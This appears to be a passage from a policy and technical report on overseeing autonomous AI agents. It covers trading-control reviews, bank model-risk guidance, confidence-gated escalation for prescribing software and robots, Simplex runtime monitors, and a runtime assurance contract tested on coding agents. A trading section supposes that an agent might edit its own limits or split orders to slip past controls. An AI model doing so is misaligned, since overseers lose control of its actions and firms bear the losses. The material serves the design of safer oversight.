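The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and that many ran them on an internal server so that a faulty order could not leave the firm. Firms also introduced new algorithms cautiously, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

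The weaknesses were mostly in testing and supervision. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or did not appear to cover a wide range of market conditions. In some cases nobody was clearly responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand how they worked. Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the algorithms had been developed. The FCA required formal attestations from two firms to ensure they made progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

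The good result on pre-trade controls deserves some caution because the FCA relied on the firms' own assessments and supporting documents, followed by data requests and meetings. These sources can show that a firm has a price limit and a reason for setting it at 3%, but they are weaker evidence that the limit would work in a crisis. The gaps in testing also matter because a firm that has simulated only ordinary days doesn't know how its algorithm would behave in a crisis.

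In the United States, FINRA has begun to consider AI agents that plan and carry out several steps on their own. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some firms are exploring agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders, with varying degrees of human oversight. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) includes new material on generative AI. FINRA's main concerns about agents are that they may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that their chains of decisions can be hard to reconstruct. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than existing methods of supervision are designed for.

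These warnings are not new rules, so an agent's orders have to pass the same pre-trade controls as any other program's. But the concern about authority extends to those controls, because an agent with access to the firm's systems might be able to change its own limits, which an ordinary program cannot do. It might also discover that smaller orders get through where a large one fails, and start splitting its orders without being told to. The controls will work only if the agent cannot edit them and they apply to its orders combined.

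### Model-risk guidance for banks

Separate guidance on the statistical models that banks use to make decisions comes closer to addressing uncertainty. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The agencies treated every model as imperfect and asked banks to understand how inaccurate theirs might be. They suggested presenting a range of results instead of a single figure, because a single figure can give a false impression of precision. They also asked banks to document each model's limitations so that people would not use it for unsuitable purposes.

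On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. Under the new guidance, banks should still understand a model's limitations and analyse it again before extending it to a new use. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before it has been validated, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, which for a model that produces probabilities would include checking its calibration. However, it does not appear to repeat the 2011 advice about presenting a range of results.

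SR 26-2 is also a much weaker constraint. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank simply for failing to follow it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that SR 11-7 had no such threshold.

The exclusions matter more for trading programs. SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, which probably includes Knight's router. The language model in the worked example would be outside its scope even at a large bank. The bank would still have to cover the model in its general risk management, but without specific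 guidance on how to assess it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, but they do not appear to have done so yet.

### A weak trade inside every limit

None of these market rules requires a trading algorithm to calculate its confidence in an order, or blocks an order because confidence is low. ESMA comes closest in its briefing, where it asks firms setting pre-trade limits to consider how their trading signals arise, including whether they come from AI. A firm might respond by giving a program that relies on a neural network a lower maximum order size, but that limit would apply however well supported each decision was. ESMA also notes that the EU AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so the Act's accuracy duties do not apply to it.

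Suppose the headline in the worked example was about a different company with a similar name, and the language model confused the two and estimated a 70% chance that the share price would rise. The order would still pass every check in the table and the exchange's price band, because none of them tests whether the headline is about the right company. A gate requiring at least 60% confidence would also let it through. Comparing the company's official identifier with the one attached to the news story would catch the mistake.

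A high confidence threshold would be a poor general rule for trading. If a share's price will move 20 cents up or down and trading costs the firm 1 cent a share, the firm gains 19 cents when it is right and loses 21 when it is wrong. Buying is therefore profitable on average whenever the chance of a rise exceeds 52.5%, and a threshold of 95% would block almost every profitable trade. Abstaining costs the firm only the missed profit, but fairly weak evidence is enough to justify a trade because an error loses only 2 cents more than a success earns.

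A firm can profit from trading on even weaker evidence. If the share price has a 70% chance of rising when the headline is about the right company and a 50% chance when it is about the wrong one, the firm would make money on average by buying whenever it was more than 12.5% sure that it had the right company. In this case it has the wrong one, so it loses an average of 1 cent a share, or $80 on 8,000 shares. Regulators have little reason to prevent a firm from taking that risk with its own money.

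This reasoning holds only if the order is too small to disturb the market, which the limits are meant to ensure. If the language model made the same mistake about other companies, the capital limit would block the fifth purchase of this size. But if the program sold each holding before buying the next, its open positions would stay below the capital limit, and the firm would lose about $80 each time until the strategy reached its limit of 50 executions.

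The limits are less effective when several firms make the same mistake. If 100 firms used the same language model and it confused the two companies for all of them, together they might try to buy 800,000 shares within seconds. Each firm would be within its own limits, and no broker's controls would detect the total. The exchange's price band would take effect only once the combined orders had pushed the price to the edge of the band.

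## The case for making each action depend on the agent's own confidence

Existing rules rarely make an action depend on the agent's own confidence. LaRocco and colleagues argue that prescribing software should work this way, and several recent designs for general-purpose agents include the same idea.

### What an average leaves out

The retinal screening trial showed that average accuracy is a poor guide to an individual result. Clinicians also cannot use it to decide which cases to review. Suppose a prescribing system handles 10,000 renewals a day and gets 99% of them right. The 100 mistakes probably cluster among patients with incomplete records or unusual combinations of drugs.

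If clinicians have time to review 500 renewals a day, a random sample of 500 will contain about five of the mistakes. If the 500 renewals about which the system is least confident contain 60 of the mistakes, reviewing those instead catches twelve times as many for the same amount of work. The figure of 60 is invented, and a poor confidence score would find fewer, but any score that picks out mistakes better than chance improves on a random sample.

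This matters most when software acts alone. A clinician who uses advisory software sees every case and may notice a problem that the software missed. When the software is autonomous, clinicians see only the cases referred to them. A fixed rule can refer some cases, such as those of all patients whose last kidney test is more than a year old, so LaRocco and colleagues overstate the point when they describe the model's confidence as the sole mechanism for deciding when to refer. However, a fixed rule catches only the problems that somebody anticipated. A patient can trigger none of these rules and still have a combination of illnesses and drugs that the system has rarely encountered, in which case a good confidence estimate would be lower.

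A confidence gate can also be less restrictive than an outside limit. A regulator worried about kidney disease might bar the software from renewing any drug for patients who have it. If the software handles most of these patients well, a gate would hold back only the renewals the software is unsure about, and the other patients would get their drugs without waiting.

The argument also applies to driving, where a car's uncertainty about one object may be the only sign that it should slow down. The argument is weaker in trading, because a firm can profit from low-confidence trades.

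### From an estimate to an action

Suppose a patient asks to renew a blood pressure drug that can be dangerous for people with failing kidneys, and her last kidney test was 14 months ago. The system first estimates the probability that renewing the drug is right. It might use the probability its model outputs, or run several models and measure how much they agree. In this case, the estimate is 0.97.

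The developer has to calibrate such scores before anyone relies on them, by comparing them with the correct decisions for past requests that the model did not train on. If renewal was right in only 93% of the past requests that scored about 0.97, the system should lower that score to 0.93. LaRocco and colleagues consider this step essential because neural networks are often miscalibrated and language models tend to be overconfident.

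The confidence threshold depends on the stakes. If wrongly renewing the blood pressure drug does 1,000 units of harm and referring the patient to a clinician does 20, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.98. Wrongly renewing a statin might do only 100 units of harm, which gives a threshold of 0.8. A confidence of 0.93 is therefore enough to renew the statin but not the blood pressure drug.

The system could first get a new kidney test, which might settle the question. Suppose the test and the delay do 2 units of harm, and there is an 80% chance of a normal result, which would raise the confidence to 0.99. The system would then renew the drug, with an expected harm of 10 units. After an abnormal result, it would refer the patient, with an expected harm of 20 units. The expected total is 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 units, compared with 20 for an immediate referral and 70 for renewing without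 a test. When no available information would help, the system should escalate the request or decline to act on it.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends this reasoning to tasks with many steps. In its method, a cheaper language model keeps updating its estimate of whether it will eventually succeed, and hands the task to a stronger model when that is expected to give a better result. The paper derives a simple threshold for making this decision from the current step alone. In simulations the best threshold is different, because waiting can be worthwhile when the next step may resolve the doubt. The method also fails in the simulations when the model's confidence is miscalibrated. According to the paper, it is still an empirical question whether the signals from current language models are calibrated well enough.

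Finally, the system records its confidence, the threshold, what it did and why. After an accident, investigators can then tell whether the system acted despite low confidence or was confident and wrong. The records of the Tempe crash did not show this.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible answers, and the agent acts only if the set contains exactly one. The method can set a threshold without correcting the confidence scores first. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Choosing the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire.

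Suppose the developer has 19 past instructions and knows the right action for each. For every instruction, the developer records the confidence the robot's language model gave the right action, and ranks the 19 values from highest to lowest. To keep the right action 90% of the time, the developer uses the 18th value as the threshold. If that value is 0.30, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.30. The table shows what the robot would do with three new instructions.

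| Instruction | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Something else | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | One action left, so it acts |
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Two left, so it asks which bowl |
| "Warm up my lunch" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | Three left, so it asks |

The method works because, if the new instruction comes from the same source as the old ones, the confidence in its right action is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the bottom two places, which has a 10% chance. In general, with N past cases and an accepted failure rate of ε, the developer uses the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

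A higher reliability target requires more past cases. With 19 cases and a target of 99%, the formula selects the 20th of 19 values, which does not exist, so the robot has to keep every action and always ask for help. A 99% target is useful only with at least 99 past cases, and a 99.9% target needs at least 999.

The guarantee holds even if the language model's confidence is badly calibrated, as long as new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If the model often gives the right action a low score, the threshold falls, more actions pass it and the robot asks for help more often. Poor confidence estimates therefore take up more of people's time but do not reduce the success rate.

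The guarantee is also limited because it applies to all tasks together, including those where the robot asked for help, so the error rate can be higher when the robot acts alone. Suppose the robot acts alone on 700 of 1,000 tasks and asks about the other 300. With a 90% target, the method can rule out the right action in 100 tasks, and all 100 might be among the 700. About 14% of the robot's unsupervised actions would then be wrong, even though the system met its target. A regulator concerned about unsupervised errors would have to measure them separately.

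### Asking for help in robot planning

Ren and colleagues built an early system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot's language model proposes several next actions and labels them with letters. The system adds a final option, "an option not listed here", and has the model choose a letter. It uses the probability of each letter as the confidence in that action. The probabilities of whole sentences would have been unreliable for this comparison because they depend heavily on sentence length.

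They calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios. They then made it stricter until they could be 99% sure it would meet the target, because the scenarios might be unrepresentative by chance. When the robot asks for help, it shows the person the remaining actions, and the person chooses the right one or stops the robot if none is right.

Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment. A robot with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent steps completes the whole task only about 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole tasks, using the lowest confidence at any step as the score for the task. Errors would also compound for an agent that checks a patient's record, chooses a dose and sends a prescription.

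In tests with simulated and real robots, the method reached the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. Its guarantee of those success rates assumes that people always answer correctly. Waiting for an answer does little harm when a robot is working in a kitchen, unlike when a car is on a motorway.

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a group of AI models that debate a question and combine their probabilities. If only one answer remains plausible, the system acts. Otherwise, it passes the plausible answers to a person. The paper contrasts this with a system that acts only when confidence reaches a fixed threshold of 0.95 and otherwise returns no answer. A reviewer who receives two plausible answers has less work than one who receives none, but may overlook a third that the system discarded.

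### Three requirements for software that prescribes

LaRocco and colleagues set three minimum requirements for software that prescribes without a clinician's approval. The software must stop and refer the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below calibrated thresholds. It must show the clinician which kind of uncertainty caused the referral. It must also record the reasoning behind each decision.

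The explanation matters because the clinician should respond differently to each kind of uncertainty. When the evidence favours no single drug (aleatoric uncertainty), LaRocco and colleagues want the software to show the competing options. When the patient is unlike those in the training data (epistemic uncertainty), they want it to show no recommendation. The software has no tested basis for one, and people often follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias).

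LaRocco and colleagues call the record of each decision "inferential transparency". They contrast it with "documentation transparency", which covers material such as the accuracy figures and model cards on which the FDA's draft guidance relies. Such a record would also help to assign liability. Responsibility for a bad outcome rests more naturally with the clinician if they chose between two reasonable drugs, and more plausibly with the developer if the software failed to recognise that the patient was outside its competence. This division works only if the software can tell the two situations apart, which is difficult when a patient is both unusual and ambiguous.

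According to LaRocco and colleagues, software that meets these requirements resembles closely supervised decision support more than an autonomous agent. They consider this a central result because it suggests that safety leaves little room for autonomy in prescribing. The amount of autonomy depends on how often the software refers cases to clinicians. Clinicians still do much of the work if it refers 40% of its cases, but software that refers only 1% is autonomous in almost every case, however good its records are.

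LaRocco and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that doctors routinely use drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Another is that regulators of automated driving rely on restricted conditions and on investigating crashes. A third is that calibration may be unstable with real patients, so narrow limits on what the software can prescribe might be safer than a confidence score. LaRocco's team accepts that the estimates will be imperfect, but replies that once software has the authority to prescribe, someone must be able to check how sure it was about each decision. This reply is convincing for a service that covers 192 drugs, as Utah's pilot does, because nobody could write limits for every combination. It is less convincing for an insulin controller, which adjusts one drug and can rely on dose limits.

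### What clinicians said

LaRocco and colleagues tested these ideas in an online survey of 136 US clinicians authorized to prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. They worked in many specialties, and 86% already used AI at work for tasks such as taking notes or searching the literature.

Few respondents wanted software to prescribe without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex medical problems. It fell to 14% for the same refills when patients had complex problems, and was 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs.

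The survey then described a mechanism that halts the agent and sends the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a set threshold. When asked how much this would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the mechanism. But this answer was also true of clinicians who would never permit AI prescribing, and the question had no separate option for them. Support for autonomous prescribing was low overall, so the 67.4% may include many of them. The result is therefore better evidence that clinicians reject AI prescribing without the mechanism than that they would accept it with the mechanism.

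Clinicians also rated the safety of two agents on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant about as safe as an agent that never escalates. An agent with calibrated escalation scored 3.71 on average and one with uncalibrated escalation scored 2.06. Surprisingly, clinicians considered uncalibrated escalation less safe than none, perhaps because they thought it gives false reassurance. However, the questionnaire didn't define "calibrated", so some may have taken "uncalibrated" to mean faulty. The scores therefore show that clinicians prefer a mechanism that sounds reliable, but not how much they value calibration itself.

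The questions about the two kinds of uncertainty were clearer because they described situations without technical terms. In one, several drugs were reasonable choices and the evidence did not favour any of them. In the other, the software had little data on patients like the one being treated. About 60% of clinicians said the two situations required fundamentally different approaches.

| What the software should show | Several defensible drugs | Unfamiliar kind of patient |
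|---|---|---|
| Competing options with relative confidence | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

LaRocco and colleagues predicted a shift in this direction. Still, fewer than half of the clinicians wanted the software to withhold its suggestions about an unfamiliar patient, and some wrote that they would like to see both the data and the options. Many clinicians apparently want the software's suggestions even when it has little basis for them, which is when automation bias could do the most damage.

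The survey also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had prescribed. In all four scenarios, clinicians held organisations, such as the AI company and the hospital, more responsible than the doctor and patient. When the agent had not escalated the case, they blamed the AI company somewhat more if the agent had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. When the agent had escalated the case and the doctor had agreed with it, they held the doctor slightly more responsible if the agent had reported low confidence. LaRocco and colleagues interpret this as willingness to accept responsibility for an informed decision, but the difference was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 5. Clinicians showed less willingness in their written comments, with one writing that "if providers are taking liability, they should be compensated".

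Most of the respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, so the results may not represent US prescribers generally. The 67.4% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which covers only random variation and not differences between hospitals or between people who answer surveys and people who don't. LaRocco and colleagues expect that the topic attracted clinicians with negative views. They did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility when they had little time to study a case, as might often happen with escalated cases. Most importantly, the survey collected opinions about hypothetical software and did not measure patient outcomes, so it cannot show that a confidence gate would prevent injuries.

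### Designs for agents in general

Outside medicine, engineers have begun to build confidence checks into general agent designs. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a structure in which one part of the system decides what an agent may do and another carries it out. It represents confidence as eight numbers covering the clarity of the request, the context, the data, the model, the chosen tool or provider, the applicable policy, checks during execution, and how recent the information is.

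In their example, the scores range from 0.84 for the model to 1.00 for the policy. The system proceeds with a warning because the scores for the model and the data are low. In other cases, it could proceed normally, retry, use a fallback, escalate or terminate. The thresholds depend on what the action could do. An uncertain summary that someone can easily correct may go ahead with a warning, but a low-confidence financial transfer must not.

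Sharma and Shah suggest combining the eight scores with a weighted geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one score is very low. With equal weights, their example gives about 0.91. If the information were badly out of date and its score fell from 0.95 to 0.20, the geometric mean would fall to 0.75 and the ordinary average to 0.82. If the system also keeps the separate scores, it can identify the weak one and look for newer information.

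A combined score of 0.91 does not mean the action has a 91% chance of being right, since the formula never compares the score with results. Sharma and Shah leave calibration to a later document. They also warn that if two scores depend on the same evidence, the formula counts it twice.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) deals with a narrower problem. If an agent sends no answer, the people working with it can't tell whether it has crashed, is still working or has declined to decide. The protocol therefore gives abstention its own message, with a category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or lack of authority. A coordinating service records the message and passes the case to a suitable person, who can tell from the category whether to look for more information, interpret a policy or obtain someone's approval. An organisation can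 also count the messages, and a sudden increase might mean that the agent has lost access to a database.

The protocol lets an agent attach a confidence score to its work but gives the score no fixed meaning. Shahid and colleagues leave calibration to the system's operator. Their sample policy requires a full review for scores below 0.70, a spot check for scores from 0.70 up to 0.85, and a full review of all highly critical tasks. These thresholds are only illustrative, and an operator who copied them for a different model could not know what error rate they would allow.

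*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) describes a third design, which bases oversight on an action's risk instead of the agent's confidence. The system checks each action beforehand and requires more oversight as the risk rises. At the lowest level, the agent acts alone. Above that, it prepares the action and a person confirms it, and at the highest level it cannot act until a person authorises it. An agent that was 99.9% sure about a very risky action could still need approval. The system records the estimated risk, the oversight it required, whether the agent met the requirement, and whether the check came before the action.

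Zagarella also proposes adjusting oversight based on the agent's past performance. One failed check increases oversight immediately, and only a sustained run of passes reduces it again. For example, an agent that issues refunds without approval might need a person's confirmation after one failed check, until it passes 50 checks in a row. This rule relies on verified results, so it can restrict an agent that is confidently wrong, which a confidence gate cannot do. But it responds only after a failure, which is too late if the first failure kills someone.

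These designs are only proposals. Sharma and Shah's is a draft with no performance results. The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol is a public draft with two working implementations, but Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs studies in real workplaces. Zagarella's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no formal standing and expires on 25 February 2027. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, also suggest that a person might have to authorise high-risk or low-confidence actions. Their example is an e-mail assistant that they have not evaluated.

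### Who should set the threshold?

None of these designs settles who chooses the threshold, which determines how many errors people must accept in return for fewer interruptions. Sharma and Shah leave the choice to policy, Shahid and colleagues to the operator, and Zagarella to whoever deploys the system.

The clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey also disagreed on the answer, and no option won a majority. In total, 59.5% chose a regulator, a regulator with adjustments by clinicians, an independent clinical board, or a body that included patients and other interested groups. Only 5.3% chose the AI company. Other options included the hospital and the clinician who would review the case.

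There are good reasons not to let any one party set the threshold alone. A company that pays clinicians to review escalated cases saves money by lowering the threshold. A hospital has to find staff for the reviews, and a higher threshold means more reviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals, raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.999 increased referrals from 100 to 400, which a busy clinic might be unable to handle. The reviewing clinician knows the patients best but may want fewer interruptions, or may want to see every case to avoid blame. A regulator is more independent, but a single threshold would not suit every company's product because the products' confidence scores are not comparable.

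A regulator or clinical board could consult patients and clinicians, then set the highest acceptable error rate for unsupervised renewals of each type of drug. The company would then have to find a confidence threshold that keeps its software below that rate, and prove on recent cases that it does. A hospital could raise the threshold for its own patients but not lower it. The company would have to find and test the threshold again whenever it changed the model.

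## The case for letting confidence restrict an agent but never authorise it

A safety check that blocks only low-confidence actions cannot stop an agent that is confidently wrong. Under Zabolotnii's approach, an agent must still pass an independent check however confident it is, much as a trading program's order must pass every pre-trade control however promising the trade looks. The engineering behind this view is about thirty years old.

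### The Simplex design

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, an architecture that let operators replace control software while the equipment was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never adopted an improved process, partly because the last attempt to change its control code had halted production. The standard protection against failures was to run several copies of the software and follow the majority. This doesn't help with upgrades. If a minority of the copies run the new version, it has no effect, and if a majority do, the equipment follows the new version even when it has a bug.

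Simplex keeps a trusted controller in reserve instead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove it for a faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small checker stops it from adding or removing items and confirms that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

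A steering command is harder to check because it has no single correct answer. Sha's solution is to test whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. The monitor rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest without checking that they are correct.

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and a simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a metres, which is 40 metres here. Every tenth of a second, a monitor calculates whether the next command would leave enough room to stop. When the lorry is 50 metres away, a command to hold speed would leave 48 metres, so the monitor allows it. When the lorry is 41 metres away, the same command would leave only 39, so the monitor rejects it. The simple controller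 brakes instead, and the car stops one metre from the lorry.

The learned controller may have assigned 99.9% confidence to the lane being clear, but the monitor does not use that value. The monitor needs its own measurement of the distance, because if it relied on the learned controller's perception of the road, it would miss the lorry too.

The unproven controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash without needing to determine why the aircraft was diving. It levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

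### What the Simplex guarantee assumes

A Simplex monitor relies on a model of the physical system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its guarantee fails if the real system differs significantly from that model. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, a monitor set for a dry road still doesn't trigger braking until the lorry is 41 metres away, and the car hits the lorry at about 45 km/h.

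Simplex also needs a backup controller that engineers can prove safe, which *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes can be difficult to create. In the original design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over, which would be a serious drawback if an insulin controller performed badly for only an hour. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a version that can return control to the learned controller, and tests it on an artificial pancreas, among other systems.

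The guarantee can be narrow. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier driving system that pairs a learned model with a simple lidar detector. Geometry guarantees that the detector will find any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. The detector establishes only that something is there, so it would not have had to decide whether the woman in Tempe was a vehicle or a bicycle. However, the guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, and she was crossing the road. Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

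The earlier system could also brake unnecessarily, because it treated every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the safety monitor use the learned model's lane detection. They prove that the car is still protected if the learned model misses an obstacle, provided that lane detection works and is independent of obstacle detection. If both kinds of detection fail, the car is at greater risk than under the earlier system.

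### The Runtime Assurance Contract

No formula like the one for stopping distance can show that a prescription is safe. Designs for AI agents therefore still separate the agent from its checks, but without the mathematical guarantee. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for language models that advise industrial operators, the model proposes an action, and an independent evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and, if not, reports the first check it failed.

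Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract applies the separation to tasks with several steps. It is a specification of what an agent's control software should do, and its central rule is

permission to act = (the policy selects "act") AND (every applicable gate passes).

Each hard gate can pass, fail or return "unknown", and either a fail or an "unknown" blocks the action. The table applies the six gates to a medication order. Zabolotnii's own example involves only the context and supervision gates, and the other details are invented.

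| Gate | Condition | Medication order |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The policy allows the action, or a required reviewer has approved it | A clinician has approved the order |
| Context | Required information is fresh and traceable | The medication list is up to date |
| Evidence | Records are complete and from valid sources | The kidney result came from the hospital laboratory |
| Eligibility | The software is suitable for this task | The dosing model covers patients of this age |
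| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond in time | A clinician is available before the deadline |
| Resolution | No earlier failure remains open | Someone has resolved a failed interaction check |

In Zabolotnii's example, the agent begins with an old medication list. The context gate fails, so the agent has to retrieve a new list. The order also requires review, so the agent then escalates it to a clinician. If the clinician approves, the system checks all the gates again before releasing the order. The approval covers only the version the clinician saw, so it lapses if the dose or the patient's information changes. If no clinician can respond in time, the agent must defer or stop.

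The contract has five invariants, or rules that must always hold:

- A learned component cannot authorise a consequential action or change the limits on its own autonomy.
- A failed or unknown mandatory gate blocks the action.
- Low confidence may reduce the agent's autonomy, but high confidence does not waive an independent check.
- If a required review lacks a qualified person, capacity or time, the agent defers or stops. Silence never counts as approval.
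- A missing record of a step is a failure of the system in operation, not paperwork to complete later.

The first rule also applies to AI models that supervise other models. Under the contract, a supervising model's conclusion that an order looks safe is evidence that can influence the next step, but it does not count as permission.

### How a weighted score lets a serious warning pass

The main alternative to hard gates is to combine the warnings into one score. Each warning has a value from 0 to 1 and a weight, and the system acts if the weighted sum is below a threshold. Zabolotnii found this method in a software vendor's introductory example, which weights three probabilities by 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and quarantines a message if their weighted sum reaches 0.6. If the only warning is an 85% probability that the message is asking for a password, the score is 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38, and the message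 gets through. It would get through even if the probability were 100%, because the score would be only 0.45.

The next table applies the same weights to an invented medication order. A dangerous drug interaction has a weight of 0.45, an out-of-date medication list 0.30 and a kidney problem 0.25. Each warning is either present or absent.

| Warnings present | Score | Weighted score, threshold 0.6 | Hard gates |
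|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Acts | Acts |
| Interaction | 0.45 | Acts | Blocks |
| Old list and kidney problem | 0.55 | Acts | Blocks |
| Interaction and old list | 0.75 | Blocks | Blocks |

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would remove the difference between the score and the gates. Zabolotnii proves that, if all warnings are yes-or-no and each occurs alone in at least one case, the two methods agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any single warning then blocks the action, so the score is as strict as the gates only when the absence of one warning can no longer compensate for the presence of another.

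The proof does not cover warnings expressed as probabilities. With a threshold of 0.25, an 85% chance of a kidney problem scores only 0.21, and the order goes ahead. A hard gate could stop it, but someone would have to decide how likely a kidney problem must be before the gate blocks the order. So hard gates still need thresholds, and Chow's rule still applies to them. Hard gates do prevent a good result on one check from offsetting a bad result on another.

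### Tests of the contract

Zabolotnii tested the gates on coding agents, using 174 constructed file changes. Half were harmless and half contained a fault, such as writing to a forbidden file or including a password. The correct response was to block 63 of the 87 faulty changes and send the other 24 to human review. Zabolotnii compared the gates with the vendor's weighted score, the best-performing weighted score and a simpler check of whether the agent had declared a permitted action.

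| Result | Hard gates | Score, vendor's settings | Score, best settings | Permission check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, should have been blocked (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Allowed, needed review (of 24) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Refused, harmless (of 87) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The vendor's settings performed very badly, but they came from an introductory example, and the vendor's more detailed guide gives each hazard its own threshold. The weighted score matched the hard gates on every case with 30 of the 114 combinations of weights and thresholds, including the best settings, which Zabolotnii chose after seeing the results. The test is therefore strong evidence against one badly chosen score, but not against weighted scores in general.

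In the first run, the hard gates allowed seven of the 24 changes that needed review. Zabolotnii then improved the detectors and tested them again on the same cases, so the perfect results in the table partly reflect corrections made with those cases in view. An earlier version of the paper reported 280 cases, but most were near-copies, and Zabolotnii replaced them in October 2026.

A harder test used 124 cases written by an AI model from another company. The model was given the policy and a public description of the gates, but not their code or the earlier cases. Of the 79 faulty changes, the hard gates allowed 35, and the weighted score with the best settings allowed the same 35. With the vendor's settings, the score allowed 78. Some of the 35 were not true misses, because they contained fake passwords that the detectors deliberately ignore, fell outside the detectors' purpose or resulted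 from the test setup. That leaves 16 misses among 62 relevant faults, or about a quarter. No detector raised a warning for these 16, so no rule for combining warnings could have caught them.

Another test examined the contract's memory of earlier steps. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18 of Zabolotnii's scripted sequences, while gates that used only the current state did so in 12. A version that accepted outdated approvals got 13 right, and one that assumed a reviewer was always available got 16. The extra rules worked as Zabolotnii intended, but the test did not measure how often such situations arise.

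In a final test of 72 attempted actions, the contract matched the labels of two AI judges every time. A conventional system that tracked the same approvals and deadlines did too, so this test showed no advantage for the contract. Every case in the study was synthetic and concerned software development. Nobody has tested the medication example on real orders. The code for the original gates is private, so others cannot repeat the main experiment.

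### Granting authority by degrees

The contract either permits an action or blocks it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, instead gives an AI system more or less influence as evidence accumulates. The organisation blends the AI's recommendation with one from a method that it has validated independently:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

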